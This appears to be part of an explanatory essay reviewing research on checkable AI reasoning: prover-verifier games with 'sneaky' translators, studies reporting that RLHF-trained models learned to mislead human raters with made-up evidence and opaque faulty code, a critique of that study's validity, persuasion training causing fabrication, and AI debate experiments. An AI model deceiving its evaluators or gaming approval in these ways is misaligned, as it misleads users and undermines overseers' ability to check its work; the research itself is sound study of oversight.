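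Kim and Lee prove that this game is in equilibrium, with no player able to gain by changing its strategy, exactly when three conditions hold: the translator always keeps the solver's answer, the verifier accepts every translation of a right answer, and the verifier accepts no argument for a wrong answer. The theorem shows that the game has the right goal, but not that training will reach it, and a verifier that is never fooled would be hard to achieve.

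The formula also rewards the translator for convincingly defending the solver's wrong answers. In the actual training, Kim and Lee instead penalized translations with above-average scores when the solver was wrong.

They used Llama-2-7b-chat, a small model from 2023, as solver and translator, and tested the system on 1,024 grade-school maths problems.

| Model | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
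| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so almost no accuracy was lost. The comparison with the ordinary game is less convincing because Kim and Lee changed several details of the original method, and their prover had to write its proof without reasoning first. They acknowledge that this could be another main cause of the prover's low accuracy.

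They also did not test whether people found the translations easier to check, which is a bigger gap. One of their examples raises doubts about this. The task is to find how many books a library lent in total if it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. After eight rounds, the translator's solution lists 42 for yesterday, calculates 126 for today, and then gives the answer 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator's solution shows the same two steps and gives the answer 126. The missing sum is easy here, but in a harder problem the missing step could be the one people most need to see.

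### When approval is the reward

Many developers train models on human approval, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Usually, people compare or rate a model's answers, a second "reward model" learns to predict their judgments, and the developers train the first model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If people approve of answers that only look right, the first model can learn to produce more of them.

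Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two tasks. In one, 35 people had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long text. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. After RLHF, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' answers, but the answers were hardly more accurate. People also accepted many more of the wrong ones:

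| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model trained on judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with a reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, with a reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models backed wrong answers with more believable made-up evidence and more consistent arguments. Faulty programs became harder to read, and some passed every test the students wrote.

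These results now look much less reliable. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the reward model for the question task had never seen the text that the questions were about. The model being trained saw only the beginning of that text, which in 86% to 88% of cases did not contain enough information to find the answer. The model could therefore still learn to sound correct, even though it had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

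When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full text and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They repeated only one of the three set-ups, without the human part, so nobody knows whether the remaining wrong answers would have fooled people. But the original experiment is no longer good evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading.

In a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues defend withholding the source text from the reward model by arguing that real people often have no time to check long sources, which is true of many teams. A committee that rates an AI's advice without opening the files has as little to check it against as this reward model did, so developers should be wary of training on its ratings.

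Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the general risk, and other work supports it. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, over 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, but in a marketplace scenario the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unsupported claims and true statements chosen to mislead. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) found that rewarding a model only for changing beliefs substantially increased bad behaviour, including fabrication. Better starting models, guidance on acceptable strategies and a reward that took honesty into account reduced this behaviour, and combining them could even make the model more persuasive.

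The prover-verifier game is safer than rewarding approval alone, because its reward also depends on whether the answer is right. When Kirchner and colleagues dropped that condition and rewarded only a high score from the verifier, accuracy could fall below 20% if training went on long enough.

### From sums to disputed evidence

In a maths problem, everything needed to find a mistake is on the page, so anyone can confirm that 1,150 divided by 400 is not 3.25. But if a sneaky model claims that Gamma once failed a medical examination, a verifier could not tell from that sentence alone that it is false. If the verifier could open the airline's files, training might teach the model to point to the right record, but none of these experiments tested that.

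The game also needs problems with known answers. An airline could use past questions about licences or flying hours, but it doesn't know who would have been the best pilot.

Outside maths, small models may also be worse substitutes for people. Roytburg and colleagues found that their measure of helpful reasoning predicted how well weak models could check work in maths and logic, but was less reliable for reasoning that depended on facts.

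Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared people and models in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The 507 human participants judged statements about little-known science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two AIs, but it did not improve when a single AI argued for one answer, right or wrong (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

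Most models weaker than the debaters showed no comparable gain. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. Some of these models had less room to improve than the people did. Still, an argument that helps a person may not help a small model, so a developer who trains an AI team member against a small model should also test the results on people. The finding about a single AI is also important because most AI team members would argue alone.

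Even experiments on disputed subjects tend to use questions with known answers. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about Covid-19 from AI arguments without seeing the sources, but the researchers could score their judgments because they knew whether each claim was true.

In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) work out mathematically when someone can accept an AI's claim after a series of small checks. In their example, an AI claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser compares randomly chosen requirements with fixed records and can reject the schedule if a single check fails.

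More checks catch more false claims, but they also give people more chances to reject a true claim by mistake. Suppose a schedule has 20 requirements, and the organiser checking it wrongly sees a conflict in 2% of checks. Ten checks would miss a single real conflict half the time, while a sound schedule would pass all ten 82% of the time. Checking all 20 requirements would leave none unexamined, but a sound schedule would pass only 67% of the time.

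Zhang and colleagues limit their proofs to statements that are definitely true or false, such as "Gamma passed the simulator test on 12 March". This excludes judgements such as "Gamma is the best pilot".
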